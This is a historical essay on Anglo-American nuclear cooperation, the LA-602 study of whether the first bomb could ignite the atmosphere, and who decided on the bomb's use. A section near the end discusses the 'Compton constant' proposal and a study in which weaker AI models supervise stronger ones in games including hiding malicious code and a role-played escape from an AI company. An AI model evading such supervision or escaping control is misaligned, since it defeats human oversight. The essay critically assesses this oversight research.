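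American exclusion was one reason Britain decided to build its own bomb, but Britain would probably have done so anyway. It had chosen to build plutonium reactors before the McMahon Act passed. Makins remembered the bomb as a natural step for a country that had just won a war and led the Commonwealth, and he could name only two prominent scientists who opposed it. According to an official who was there, Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues in October 1946 that he wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on it. Margaret Gowing, the program's official historian, thought ministers had acted more on an instinct that a great power should have the bomb than in response to any immediate military threat.

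The British government had spent about £100 million on atomic work by 1951 without Parliament knowing what most of it was for. It spread the cost through the budget of the Ministry of Supply, which bought equipment for the armed forces. When Churchill returned to office that year, he was surprised by the sum and, as a parliamentarian, a little shocked. But in a 1954 debate he praised Attlee's "practical, secret and effective action."

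Parliament received one hint on 12 May 1948, when the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, answered an arranged question by saying that Britain was developing all types of modern weapons, "including atomic weapons". He refused to say more, and the government asked newspapers not to publish details. Makins recalled that nobody really noticed the announcement. Some American officials seem to have missed it too. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, was alarmed that year when he thought he had discovered that Britain was working on a bomb. Bush, in *British Plutonium Production*, had to explain that the British had broken no agreement.

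### Trading away the veto

By late 1947 the American program was running short of uranium while Britain was building up a stockpile. Under a deal of July 1946 the two countries had been splitting new uranium ore equally, but Britain had no large reactors to use its share in. The State Department decided to reopen talks to get the British stockpile and a larger share of the ore from the Belgian Congo. It also wanted to end the British veto over American use of the bomb.

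The resulting arrangement, called the modus vivendi, replaced the Quebec Agreement on 7 January 1948. Britain gave up its veto and let the United States take most of the available uranium. In return the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, which included health and safety, radioisotopes, the detection of distant nuclear explosions and some kinds of reactor, but not weapon design.

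Vandenberg's anger and the negotiations of 1947 show that American officials thought the consent clause was still in force more than a year after the McMahon Act, and that they considered it worth bargaining to remove. The National Security Archive, however, attributes the end of the clause to the Act.

This time the administration consulted Congress's joint committee on atomic energy, but it still avoided a public agreement. A State Department script for presenting the deal described it as an informal arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval. The script's writer hoped to avoid giving each member a copy.

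Even the nine areas led to quarrels. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission allowed Cyril Smith, one of its metallurgists, to discuss plutonium with British colleagues, then withdrew permission after he had reached England. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, links the affair to a breakdown of cooperation.

Attlee tried to regain some of Britain's lost influence in December 1950, when he flew to Washington after Truman seemed to suggest that he might use the bomb in Korea. Truman told him that he would not use it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman said no, because writing down a man's word did not make it any better. Truman's advisers, horrified at what Congress might say, persuaded him to replace the promise with a vaguer sentence in the public statement, then asked the British to delete the original from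 their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files. Makins admired the final wording, which let Attlee tell the Commons he was satisfied and Truman tell Congress he had given no real assurances.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb off north-western Australia on 3 October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. After that, the ban on sharing made little sense. Congress amended the law to allow exchanges with allies that had made substantial progress of their own, and in July 1958 the two governments signed a new agreement on nuclear weapons. When scientists from the two countries compared their work, the British were level in basic science and ahead in a few places, but Makins said they were "lagging miles behind" in engineering. Britain also got the design of an American submarine reactor.

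### Why the codebreakers stayed partners

In codebreaking, the same two governments were just as wary at first but ended up sharing almost everything. In February 1941, while the United States was still neutral, four Americans brought Bletchley Park a copy of the US machine for reading Japan's diplomatic cipher. The British showed them the work on Enigma only after Churchill agreed, and made them promise to report it to very few people at home. The US Navy soon complained that the British were withholding information.

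Bletchley could not read the German submarines' main cipher for most of 1942, and the US Navy, which was losing ships to them along its own coast, decided to build its own bombes. The two navies agreed that October to work together on submarine messages. In May 1943, the month when Cherwell, Hopkins and Bush were arguing about the bomb, Bletchley and the US War Department made a wider deal known as BRUSA. The British would lead on German and Italian ciphers and the Americans on Japanese ones. They would exchange results and methods, and let each other's staff into their centers.

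On 5 March 1946 Britain and the United States extended their signals intelligence partnership into peacetime with an agreement later called UKUSA. Each agreed to share nearly everything it learned from intercepting and breaking foreign communications, and to tell outsiders nothing without the other's consent. General Hoyt Vandenberg signed for the United States; his uncle, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, would soon demand an end to the British veto over American use of the atomic bomb. Within weeks of the agreement, Truman told Attlee that full cooperation on atomic energy covered only basic science.

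Mutual need best explains the difference. Foreign governments kept changing their ciphers, so codebreakers could never finish the job, and the Americans needed Britain's skilled staff and its listening stations across the empire every day. But by 1945 the Americans needed very little more from Britain to make bombs. The atomic relationship supports this explanation, because cooperation continued wherever the Americans needed help, in finding uranium and in gathering intelligence on foreign programs.

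Commerce explains part of the dispute in 1943, when each side suspected the other of planning for postwar industry. Codebreaking offered no comparable commercial gain. But Churchill gave up Britain's commercial claims at Quebec, and the Americans still ended the exchange three years later, so commerce cannot account for much of what happened after the war.

Spy scandals did more damage. Nunn May's arrest helped harden the McMahon Act, and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 wrecked talks on a closer partnership. Makins conceded that the spies gave the Americans "a fairly valid excuse" for refusing. But it was partly an excuse, because the codebreaking partnership survived in 1951 when two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow and suspicion fell on Kim Philby, Britain's intelligence liaison in Washington.

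The McMahon Act best explains why the break lasted so long. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both came to want more exchange with Britain than the law allowed, but neither could provide it without Congress. No such law restricted UKUSA, because Congress had never debated it.

A secret promise binds only the people who know about it. That was enough for UKUSA, because the agencies that signed it were also responsible for carrying it out, and legislators were unlikely to outlaw an exchange they had not heard of. Roosevelt's promises to Britain about the bomb depended on more people. His own officials did not always know about them, and Truman inherited one without an authenticated copy. Once Hiroshima had made the bomb public, Congress was bound to pass laws about it. The agreement with Britain was still secret, so Congress wrote those laws as if Britain had no claim.

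## Judging a catastrophic risk in secret: could the first atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

American physicists discussed whether a single atomic explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world and kill everyone. Nobody outside the project had a say about this danger, although a year later the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a say in whether the United States could drop the bomb on another country.

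The physicists had good reasons to think the first atomic bomb test was safe, so it is unfair to say they tested the bomb without knowing whether it would end the world, as people who warn about AI often do. But only people working on the bomb judged those reasons, and they did so in secret. Nobody else could have discovered a mistake in time.

### Who asked and who checked

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight of them, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. The group also discussed a much larger weapon they called the Super, which later became the hydrogen bomb. In the Super, the heat of a fission bomb would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release far more energy. Teller saw that the same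 heat would reach the surrounding air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy.

Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan, where his superior, Arthur Compton, was on vacation. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but Bethe and Ord both place it in 1942, soon after Teller raised the question. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life.

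Meanwhile Bethe did the calculation. He was the obvious choice because he had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun in 1939. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) prints the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe said he had found the nitrogen reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. In another interview, quoted in Nautilus, he said of the idea that the atmosphere could ignite, "I didn't believe it from the first minute." Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos for a fuller treatment.

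Teller, who had raised the danger, therefore chose the person who would examine it most closely, and later wrote up the answer with him. Compton was the most senior person known to have heard about the danger, but Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones, and that the idea continued to trouble Compton for years. There is no sign that anyone told the president or Congress.

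### When a reaction in the air could spread

Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which in a gas requires a very high temperature. Physicists often state such temperatures as energies. One MeV (a million electron volts) corresponds to about 12 billion degrees Celsius. For comparison, the center of the sun is at about 15 million degrees, and the middle of a fission explosion reaches tens of millions.

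If two nitrogen nuclei fused in hot air, the fragments would collide with surrounding nuclei and heat them, and more nuclei might then fuse. But the fragments and the hot nuclei would also pass energy to electrons, which come loose from their atoms at these temperatures. An electron gives off radiation, called *bremsstrahlung* (German for "braking radiation"), whenever a nucleus deflects it. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it would escape, carrying its energy away.

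The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Physicists can test for this danger by dividing the losses by the gains, a ratio they called the safety factor. If the ratio stays above 1 at every temperature, the air cools and the reaction dies out, but if it falls below 1, the reaction can sustain itself.

### What LA-602 assumed and found

The fullest surviving analysis from those years is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. They knew little about how nitrogen nuclei react, so they chose a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure, much as Szilard had wanted to do in 1939.

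Their main assumptions were:

- **Every energetic collision causes fusion.** Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they meet. The three physicists treated each pair as a target of 2 barns, its full geometric size (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). Later measurements suggest that the true figure never reaches even 1 barn.
- **Every fusion releases 17.7 MeV.** This was the yield of the most energetic outcome that they thought would happen often.
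- **The energy goes to the nuclei first.** There it can cause more fusion, whereas energy that went straight to the electrons would soon radiate away.
- **The fragments stay in the heated region.** In reality some would escape and cool it.

They also considered the hydrogen in the steam that an explosion over the sea would throw up, but found that its reactions with nitrogen would add too little energy to matter.

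With these assumptions, the energy that fusion gives each nitrogen nucleus per second is:

gain = ½ × *N* × ⟨σ*v*⟩ × *Q*

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and *Q* is the 17.7 MeV from each fusion. The term ⟨σ*v*⟩ is the target area multiplied by the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, averaged over all the speeds in the hot gas. The factor of ½ appears because each fusion uses two nuclei. If the target area is always 2 barns, the gain is about 0.42 × √*T* MeV per microsecond, where *T* is the temperature in MeV, or about 1.3 MeV per microsecond at 10 MeV.

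The air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, was in the thousands at the low end but fell quickly as the air got hotter. It reached its minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, where each nucleus's share of the radiation would be roughly 2.1 MeV for every 1.3 MeV gained. The physicists called this drop the "only disquieting feature" of their result. A factor of 1.6 was uncomfortably small for a calculation with so many unknowns, although their errors were mostly on the safe side.

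No bomb could have heated the air to anything like 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume at once, or the fast fragments would fly out into cold air before heating it. LA-602 puts the radius of this volume at about 57 meters. A sphere of air that size contains some 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating it to 10 MeV would take around 10³³ MeV, the energy of nearly 40,000 megatons of TNT. The first atomic bomb released about 21 kilotons, roughly one two-millionth of that. LA-602 also estimates that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air in this way, so the bomb fell short by a factor closer to 200 million.

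The physicists were looking ahead to thermonuclear weapons, which might come closer to igniting the atmosphere. They estimated that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters to pose that danger, compared with about 2 cubic meters for the first atomic bomb.

Even then, they thought another effect would stop the reaction. Radiation escapes easily from a small hot region, but in a large one it is likely to hit hot electrons on the way out, which give it extra energy as they scatter it. This is a form of Compton scattering, whose discovery had won Compton the Nobel Prize. The larger the burning region grew, the more energy it would lose to radiation, so they expected the reaction to go out within a few hundred meters.

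### "Impossible", and a call for further work

The abstract of LA-602 ends with the firm claim that Compton scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible." The last paragraph is more hesitant. The three physicists call it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread, but add that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable."

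These statements are consistent if we read "impossible" as a result of the physicists' model, in which a simple front of burning air moves outward and loses energy in the ways they had listed. In the closing paragraph, they acknowledged that the model might be incomplete, with a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some less simple way they had not analyzed. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred meters could still cause a worldwide disaster through the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air.

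Later work removed most of these doubts. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked Gregory Breit, who had run the physicists' censorship committee in 1940, to have his group redo the analysis from first principles. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Breit's group found better methods but reached essentially the same conclusion.

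In the 1970s physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave a simpler argument that does not depend on how easily nitrogen fuses. If the radiation could not escape, it would reach equilibrium with the hot air and absorb nearly all the energy. Burning every nitrogen nucleus in a volume of air would then heat it to less than 1.5 keV (thousandths of an MeV), thousands of times below the dangerous temperature. LA-602 includes a version of this point in its introduction. Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, later found that the oceans could ignite only if seawater had 20 times as much deuterium as it does and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in it.

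### What the physicists knew before the test

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Some accounts present LA-602 as the study that cleared it. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) has Teller and Konopinski announcing its findings six months before the test. In fact the report dates from 1946. (Sources differ on the month: IF PAN, a Polish physics institute, gives April, while Wellerstein gives 14 August.)

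The error makes the evidence available before Trinity look better documented than it is. Bethe had done his calculation in 1942. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943, but Wellerstein has looked for it and found only references to it. Bethe recalled that Konopinski's later calculations settled the matter before the test. The physicists' argument was probably much like the one in LA-602, but nobody can now check how much of it they had worked out by July 1945, or how carefully.

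The best contemporary evidence about their confidence is a letter from Teller to Fermi dated 31 October 1945, which said there was "not the remotest possibility" of the Super igniting the atmosphere. Teller thought the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts." He wanted the Super to seem safe, so he had a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubt. But he wrote the letter less than four months after Trinity, while Bethe was recalling the test 46 years later.

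By then Bethe had answered the question many times, and Wellerstein suspects that he played down the concern that remained in 1945. Bethe told Horgan that it never occurred to him at Trinity that the air might catch fire, and that he worried only about whether a component he had helped design would work. Others at Trinity did think about it. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the test would set fire to the atmosphere, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. When the flash lasted longer than James Conant had expected, he first thought that the atmosphere really had caught fire, as they had joked a few minutes earlier.

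### Three in a million

The best-known figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, written after she interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been "more than approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

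The figure of three in a million has changed in the retelling. Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and so does *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a *Guardian* report from May 2025. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in a hundred thousand, which is 90 times Horgan's figure.

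Probably none of them came from a real calculation. LA-602 compares the rates at which air gains and loses energy, which gives a ratio such as 1.6 rather than a probability. To get a probability, the physicists would have had to decide how likely each possible value of the unknown quantities was, and there is no record that they did. Three in a million may have been the largest risk Compton was willing to accept, and Buck may have mistaken it for a figure the physicists had calculated. She may also have interviewed him less than she implied. Nautilus points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

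A three-in-a-million limit is less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations.

In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and called for new calculations. Bethe wrote an irritated reply, insisting that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, reached the same conclusion in a classified letter. The government's catalog entry for the letter, *LLL comments on The Ultimate Catastrophe*, describes ignition as "completely impossible", even with bombs of unrealistically high yield.

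Bethe was right that an atomic bomb could not ignite the air. If the laws of physics rule out a reaction, its chance of happening is zero, and was zero in 1942. But the people deciding whether to test a bomb have to rely on an argument about those laws, and that argument may contain a mistake.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nuclear scientists made such a mistake nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos expected a yield of about 5 megatons. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers assumed that only one, lithium-6, would take part in the reaction. But the other, lithium-7, reacted too, and more of the energy came from it than from lithium-6. The explosion was three times as powerful as the designers had expected, and its fallout reached inhabited islands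 and a Japanese fishing boat.

Ord compares the wartime physicists with the Bravo designers, a similar team that made a major error in a similar situation. The Bravo designers had worked on their calculation for longer than the wartime physicists had spent on the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion. For a risk of human extinction, Ord would want the chance of a major error to be below 1 percent, and he doubts that the wartime physicists can claim to have met this standard.

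In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this concern into a general point. When experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that their argument is flawed can be much larger than the risk they have calculated. The total risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

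Suppose that in July 1945 the argument, if sound, put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at Buck's three in a million. Suppose also that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that ignition would have had a 1 in 100 chance if there was one. These last two numbers are only illustrations. The calculation is then:

- Sound argument: 0.000003 × 0.999 ≈ 3 in a million
- Flawed argument: 0.01 × 0.001 = 10 in a million
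- Total: about 13 in a million

More than three-quarters of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. If we take Bethe's view and replace the three in a million with zero, the total is still 10 in a million, more than three times the limit that Compton supposedly set. To reduce this remaining risk, we would need checks that make a serious flaw less likely, rather than more precise calculations of the energy balance.

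Most of the disagreement is about how dangerous a flaw would have been. I chose 1 in 100 above to make the arithmetic easy, and it is probably far too high. Castle Bravo's designers were wrong by a factor of three, but a mistake of that size would have made no difference at Trinity, where the bomb was too weak by a factor of millions even on the most generous assumptions. The physicists could see this without an accurate theory of nitrogen fusion, because it depended mainly on how much energy the bomb could release and how much air it would have to heat. If a flaw had only a one-in-a-million chance of leading to ignition, the second part of the sum would fall from 10 in a million to 1 in a billion.

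Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate prediction they could get, so an overlooked reaction could easily push the yield above it, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit and had exaggerated nearly every factor that favored ignition. The Berkeley group's largest known mistake about fusion was also in the safe direction. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite with an atomic bomb, but later found it very difficult.

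Castle Bravo is a fair warning against trusting experts who feel certain, but it is weak evidence of how often they make such mistakes, because few people remember the tests that went as predicted. The wide safety margin in the physicists' calculations is a better guide to the risk from the first atomic bomb. They were right that the bomb could not ignite the air, and with that margin they would probably have been right even if their calculations had contained an error.

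### How well they judged it

Ord credits the physicists with taking the question seriously. Oppenheimer reported the concern to his superior at once, and some of the best physicists in the world worked on it. They also had a strong personal reason to get the answer right, since they would have died with everyone else if the atmosphere had ignited.

But the conditions for judging the risk were poor. Secrecy ruled out outside review, so a possible end to human life got less independent checking than an ordinary journal article. The reviewers wanted the bomb to work because they feared that Germany would build one first. Teller had a further reason to find the air safe, since he badly wanted to build the Super. Later physicists confirmed the result, so it would be unfair to say that these motives biased it, but a reader in 1945 could not have ruled that out.

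The project could have done more to check the risk while keeping it secret. Ord suggests a group to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a second team to study the problem without seeing the first team's answer. Either would have needed only a few physicists for a few weeks, which the project could have spared. Breit's group did something close to this in 1951, six years after Trinity.

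A letter from Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning specialist in high-pressure physics, shows what an outsider might have asked. He wrote to Bethe in March 1946, before the Navy tested a bomb underwater, about the danger of starting fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" very weak. He was mainly worried that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless. Los Alamos passed the letter to Groves. The letter may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write LA-602, since the dates roughly fit, but nobody has shown that it did.

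One could also argue that secrecy improved the analysis. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, compared LA-602 with a public safety review of an American particle collider. *Seq Rerun LA-602 vs RHIC Review*, a summary of his post, describes LA-602 as a genuine discussion of the risks and the collider review as "a work of public relations." The Los Alamos physicists had no public to reassure, so they could admit that a number disturbed them. In a comment on the page *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, one reader doubted that secrecy explained the difference. The reader added that the public would have to trust secret reviewers who would get their funding only if they found the risks acceptable.

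The reader's objection seems stronger to me. Candor in a secret document helps only the few people who can read it, and LA-602 stayed classified until 1973. The collider review may have been written to reassure people, but it was public, so others could find fault with it. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticized how physicists had used such published estimates to argue that the risk was small enough.

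Nobody asked the public for consent, and during the war nobody could have done so without revealing the bomb to Germany. Ord questions whether one country, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough. That question is hard to answer, but secrecy did not prevent Oppenheimer or Compton from raising the danger with Stimson, who already knew about the bomb. Stimson could not have checked the physics, but he could have asked who had. Bethe discussed the danger publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946, eight months after the Trinity test, for which consent had mattered most.

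German leaders heard of a similar danger, that fission itself might not stop, and handled it worse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with certainty, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth might become a glowing star, but also joked about it. Nautilus reports that German physicists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war. That doubt is a more likely reason the German bomb was never built than the fear of a runaway reaction, which some people believe stopped it.

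### The Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, proposed that AI companies should have to calculate the probability of losing control of artificial superintelligence, a system better than humans at everything, before building it. He and his co-authors call this probability the Compton constant, because he understood Compton to have done a similar calculation for the bomb. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark argued that it is not enough for a company to say "we feel good about it". He put the probability at 90 percent, and hoped that if several companies calculated it, their agreement would create political pressure for common safety rules.

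Engels, Tegmark and colleagues tried to show how such a calculation might start. They had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games: the party game Mafia, in which players look for a hidden killer; a debate with a judge; a search for malicious code; and a role-played escape from an AI company. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another is expected to win about 10 games out of 11.

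They then modeled a chain of supervision in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of success, the whole chain has a 59 percent chance. For a final system with a general rating 400 points above the first supervisor's, the best chains succeeded in 51.7 percent of cases in the debate game, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10 percent in the code game and 9.4 percent in the escape game.

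This research is useful, but it falls far short of providing a Compton constant. The Los Alamos physicists could compare energy gains with losses because they had a well-tested theory of how hot matter radiates, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system more capable than people would behave. The results also depend heavily on which game is used to represent the real problem. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and that their hidden malicious code was often obvious to humans.

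The possibility of a flawed argument would therefore matter more than any risk estimate a company published. If a company reported a risk of one in a million, but there was a 10 percent chance that its method was unsound, readers would mostly need to know what could happen in that case. Tegmark's 90 percent has the same problem, and could be far too high if the games are a poor model of real supervision. Engels and colleagues compare their aim with American limits on fatal aircraft accidents and damage to reactor cores. But regulators can check those limits against years of operating experience, which nobody has with superintelligence.

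Companies would also be judging their own products, as the bomb's physicists did. Asking several companies to do the same calculation would help a little, since one might catch another's mistake, but they would all have a commercial reason to prefer a low number. Tegmark's proposal would be more convincing if outsiders could see the assumptions and repeat the work, as Breit's group did with LA-602. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* is more modest in its recommendation and lists measuring the reliability of layered supervision as a research problem, rather than a calculation that companies are ready to make.

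## Who decided inside the secret programs

The very few people at the top of the atomic bomb program made its largest decisions, and hardly anyone else knew there were decisions to make. When Oppenheimer learned that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he told one superior, and the warning seems to have gone no higher.

### Roosevelt's small circle

In October 1941 Roosevelt asked Bush to find out what a bomb would cost and told him not to start production without his permission. From then on Roosevelt kept policy within the Top Policy Group: Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Bush and Conant. Bush sent him the American scientists' conclusions in late November. Roosevelt returned them on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a note of approval that ended, "I think you had best keep this in your own safe."

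According to Gosling's official history, no single decision created the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt approved $500 million for it in December 1942, but by then the Army had taken over, the scientists were at work and the country was at war. Refusing the money would have meant undoing a year of smaller commitments.

Two scientists outside the circle had done much to bring this about. In early 1941 Ernest Lawrence complained that Briggs's uranium committee was moving too slowly. Bush made him an adviser to Briggs, and money for plutonium research soon followed. Later that year Mark Oliphant, visiting from the British program, bypassed Briggs and told Lawrence about the MAUD report. Ord traces the government's major commitment to the case the two men then made in Washington.

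In September 1942 Bush and Stimson set up a Military Policy Committee, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's research office, to oversee Groves. The committee often approved what he recommended. That November, on advice from Groves and Conant, it dropped one method of separating uranium and chose to build full-sized plants for the remaining methods without trying small ones first. Groves told Du Pont to start designing the plutonium works on 1 December, the day before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction.

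Even Groves did not control everything. In November he discovered that Compton was building Fermi's experimental reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports ground without consulting him or the program's senior scientists. Fermi's calculations suggested that the reaction would not run out of control, but an error would have put a crowded city at risk. Groves and several scientists spent a few days checking the plan, then let it go ahead.

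The Military Policy Committee first discussed a target in May 1943. Most members favored the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbor in the Pacific. A bomb that failed to explode there would sink in deep water, and they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Two years later, Groves's planners were choosing among cities, and it is hard to find a single moment when someone made that change.

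### Truman's briefings

Roosevelt had included Wallace in the circle, but he never included Truman, who succeeded Wallace as vice president. On 12 April 1945, a few hours after Roosevelt's death, Stimson told Truman that the government was developing an explosive of almost unbelievable power. He gave no details, and Truman later wrote that he had been puzzled.

Truman's full briefing came on 25 April and lasted 45 minutes. Stimson brought a three-page memorandum, in which he warned that the weapon might end modern civilization if nations failed to control it. Groves brought a 23-page report on the project's history, science, factories, money and plans. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time.

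Gosling gives a more favorable account, in which Truman asked many questions and clearly understood what the bomb meant for diplomacy. Both accounts may be right, because Truman could have seen that the bomb was important without understanding how the Army meant to use it.

Those plans were well advanced. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) quotes Groves's report: "The target is and was always expected to be Japan." The discussion of Truk partly supports this, but "always" is too strong. Many of the scientists had joined to beat Germany to the bomb, and Groves and Marshall acknowledged only in August 1944 that Germany might surrender before a bomb was ready.

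### Choosing the targets

Two committees worked out how to use the bomb. Groves set up the Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists that first met on 27 April. *Target Committee Recommendations*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says the committee began with sixteen areas of Japan and eventually chose four. The committee wanted urban areas more than three miles across that American bombers had not already burned, and it wanted the greatest psychological effect. By late May its list was Kyoto, Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata.

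Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May, with Truman's approval, to advise on wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation. The official function quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History does not mention whether to use the bomb. Stimson chaired the committee, and the members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence advised it as a Scientific Panel.

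At lunch on 31 May, Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on them. OSTI lists the objections: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. The committee agreed instead to bomb, without warning, a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. The conversation during part of that lunch was the fullest discussion senior officials had of an alternative.

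Marshall had raised concerns two days earlier but did not press them. He told an assistant secretary of war that the bomb might first be used on a purely military target, such as a naval base, and that the United States should warn people to leave any manufacturing center before bombing it.

Stimson made the one large change to the target list when he struck out Kyoto, Japan's ancient capital. By Groves's account, Stimson asked to see the list at the end of May, and insisted when Groves tried to put him off until Marshall had approved it. Groves and his staff kept arguing for Kyoto until late July, so Stimson took the question to Truman at the Potsdam conference. He argued that destroying the city might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically. A draft of the bombing order from about that date, which Wellerstein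 reproduces, has Nagasaki added by hand.

### The order and the halt

Groves himself wrote the order for the Air Force to bomb Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop further bombs as they became ready. Stimson and Marshall approved it from Potsdam, and the War Department issued it on 25 July. The British had already given the consent the Quebec Agreement required.

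Truman did not sign the order to drop the atomic bomb. The closest thing to a written command from him is a note of 31 July, "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2", but he was approving a press statement. In an interview in the early 1960s, Groves said that people imagined a formal paper in which the president named a place and a date, but "that is not the way it was done."

Officers in the Pacific therefore chose the days, and nobody had to ask Truman before changing a date or target. They bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and planned the next attack for 11 August, but brought it forward to 9 August when the forecast worsened. Cloud and smoke covered Kokura that morning, so the crew flew on to Nagasaki.

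On 10 August Groves reported to Marshall that another bomb would be ready to drop in about a week, sooner than expected. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to use it on Japan "without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids."

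Truman had taken control of the bomb but had not ruled out using it again. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes a British report that he was considering a third atomic attack only hours before he received Japan's surrender.

### How much Truman decided

In the traditional account, Truman weighed the bomb against an invasion of Japan and chose the bomb as the lesser evil. Stimson gave this account its classic form in a 1947 magazine article written to answer critics of the bombing. Truman also encouraged it, telling journalists at a dinner in December 1945 that he had made "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make."

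According to records from 1945, the planners prepared to bomb, blockade and invade Japan, and never treated the bomb and the invasion as alternatives. They set the first landing for 1 November and hoped that some part of the plan would force a surrender.

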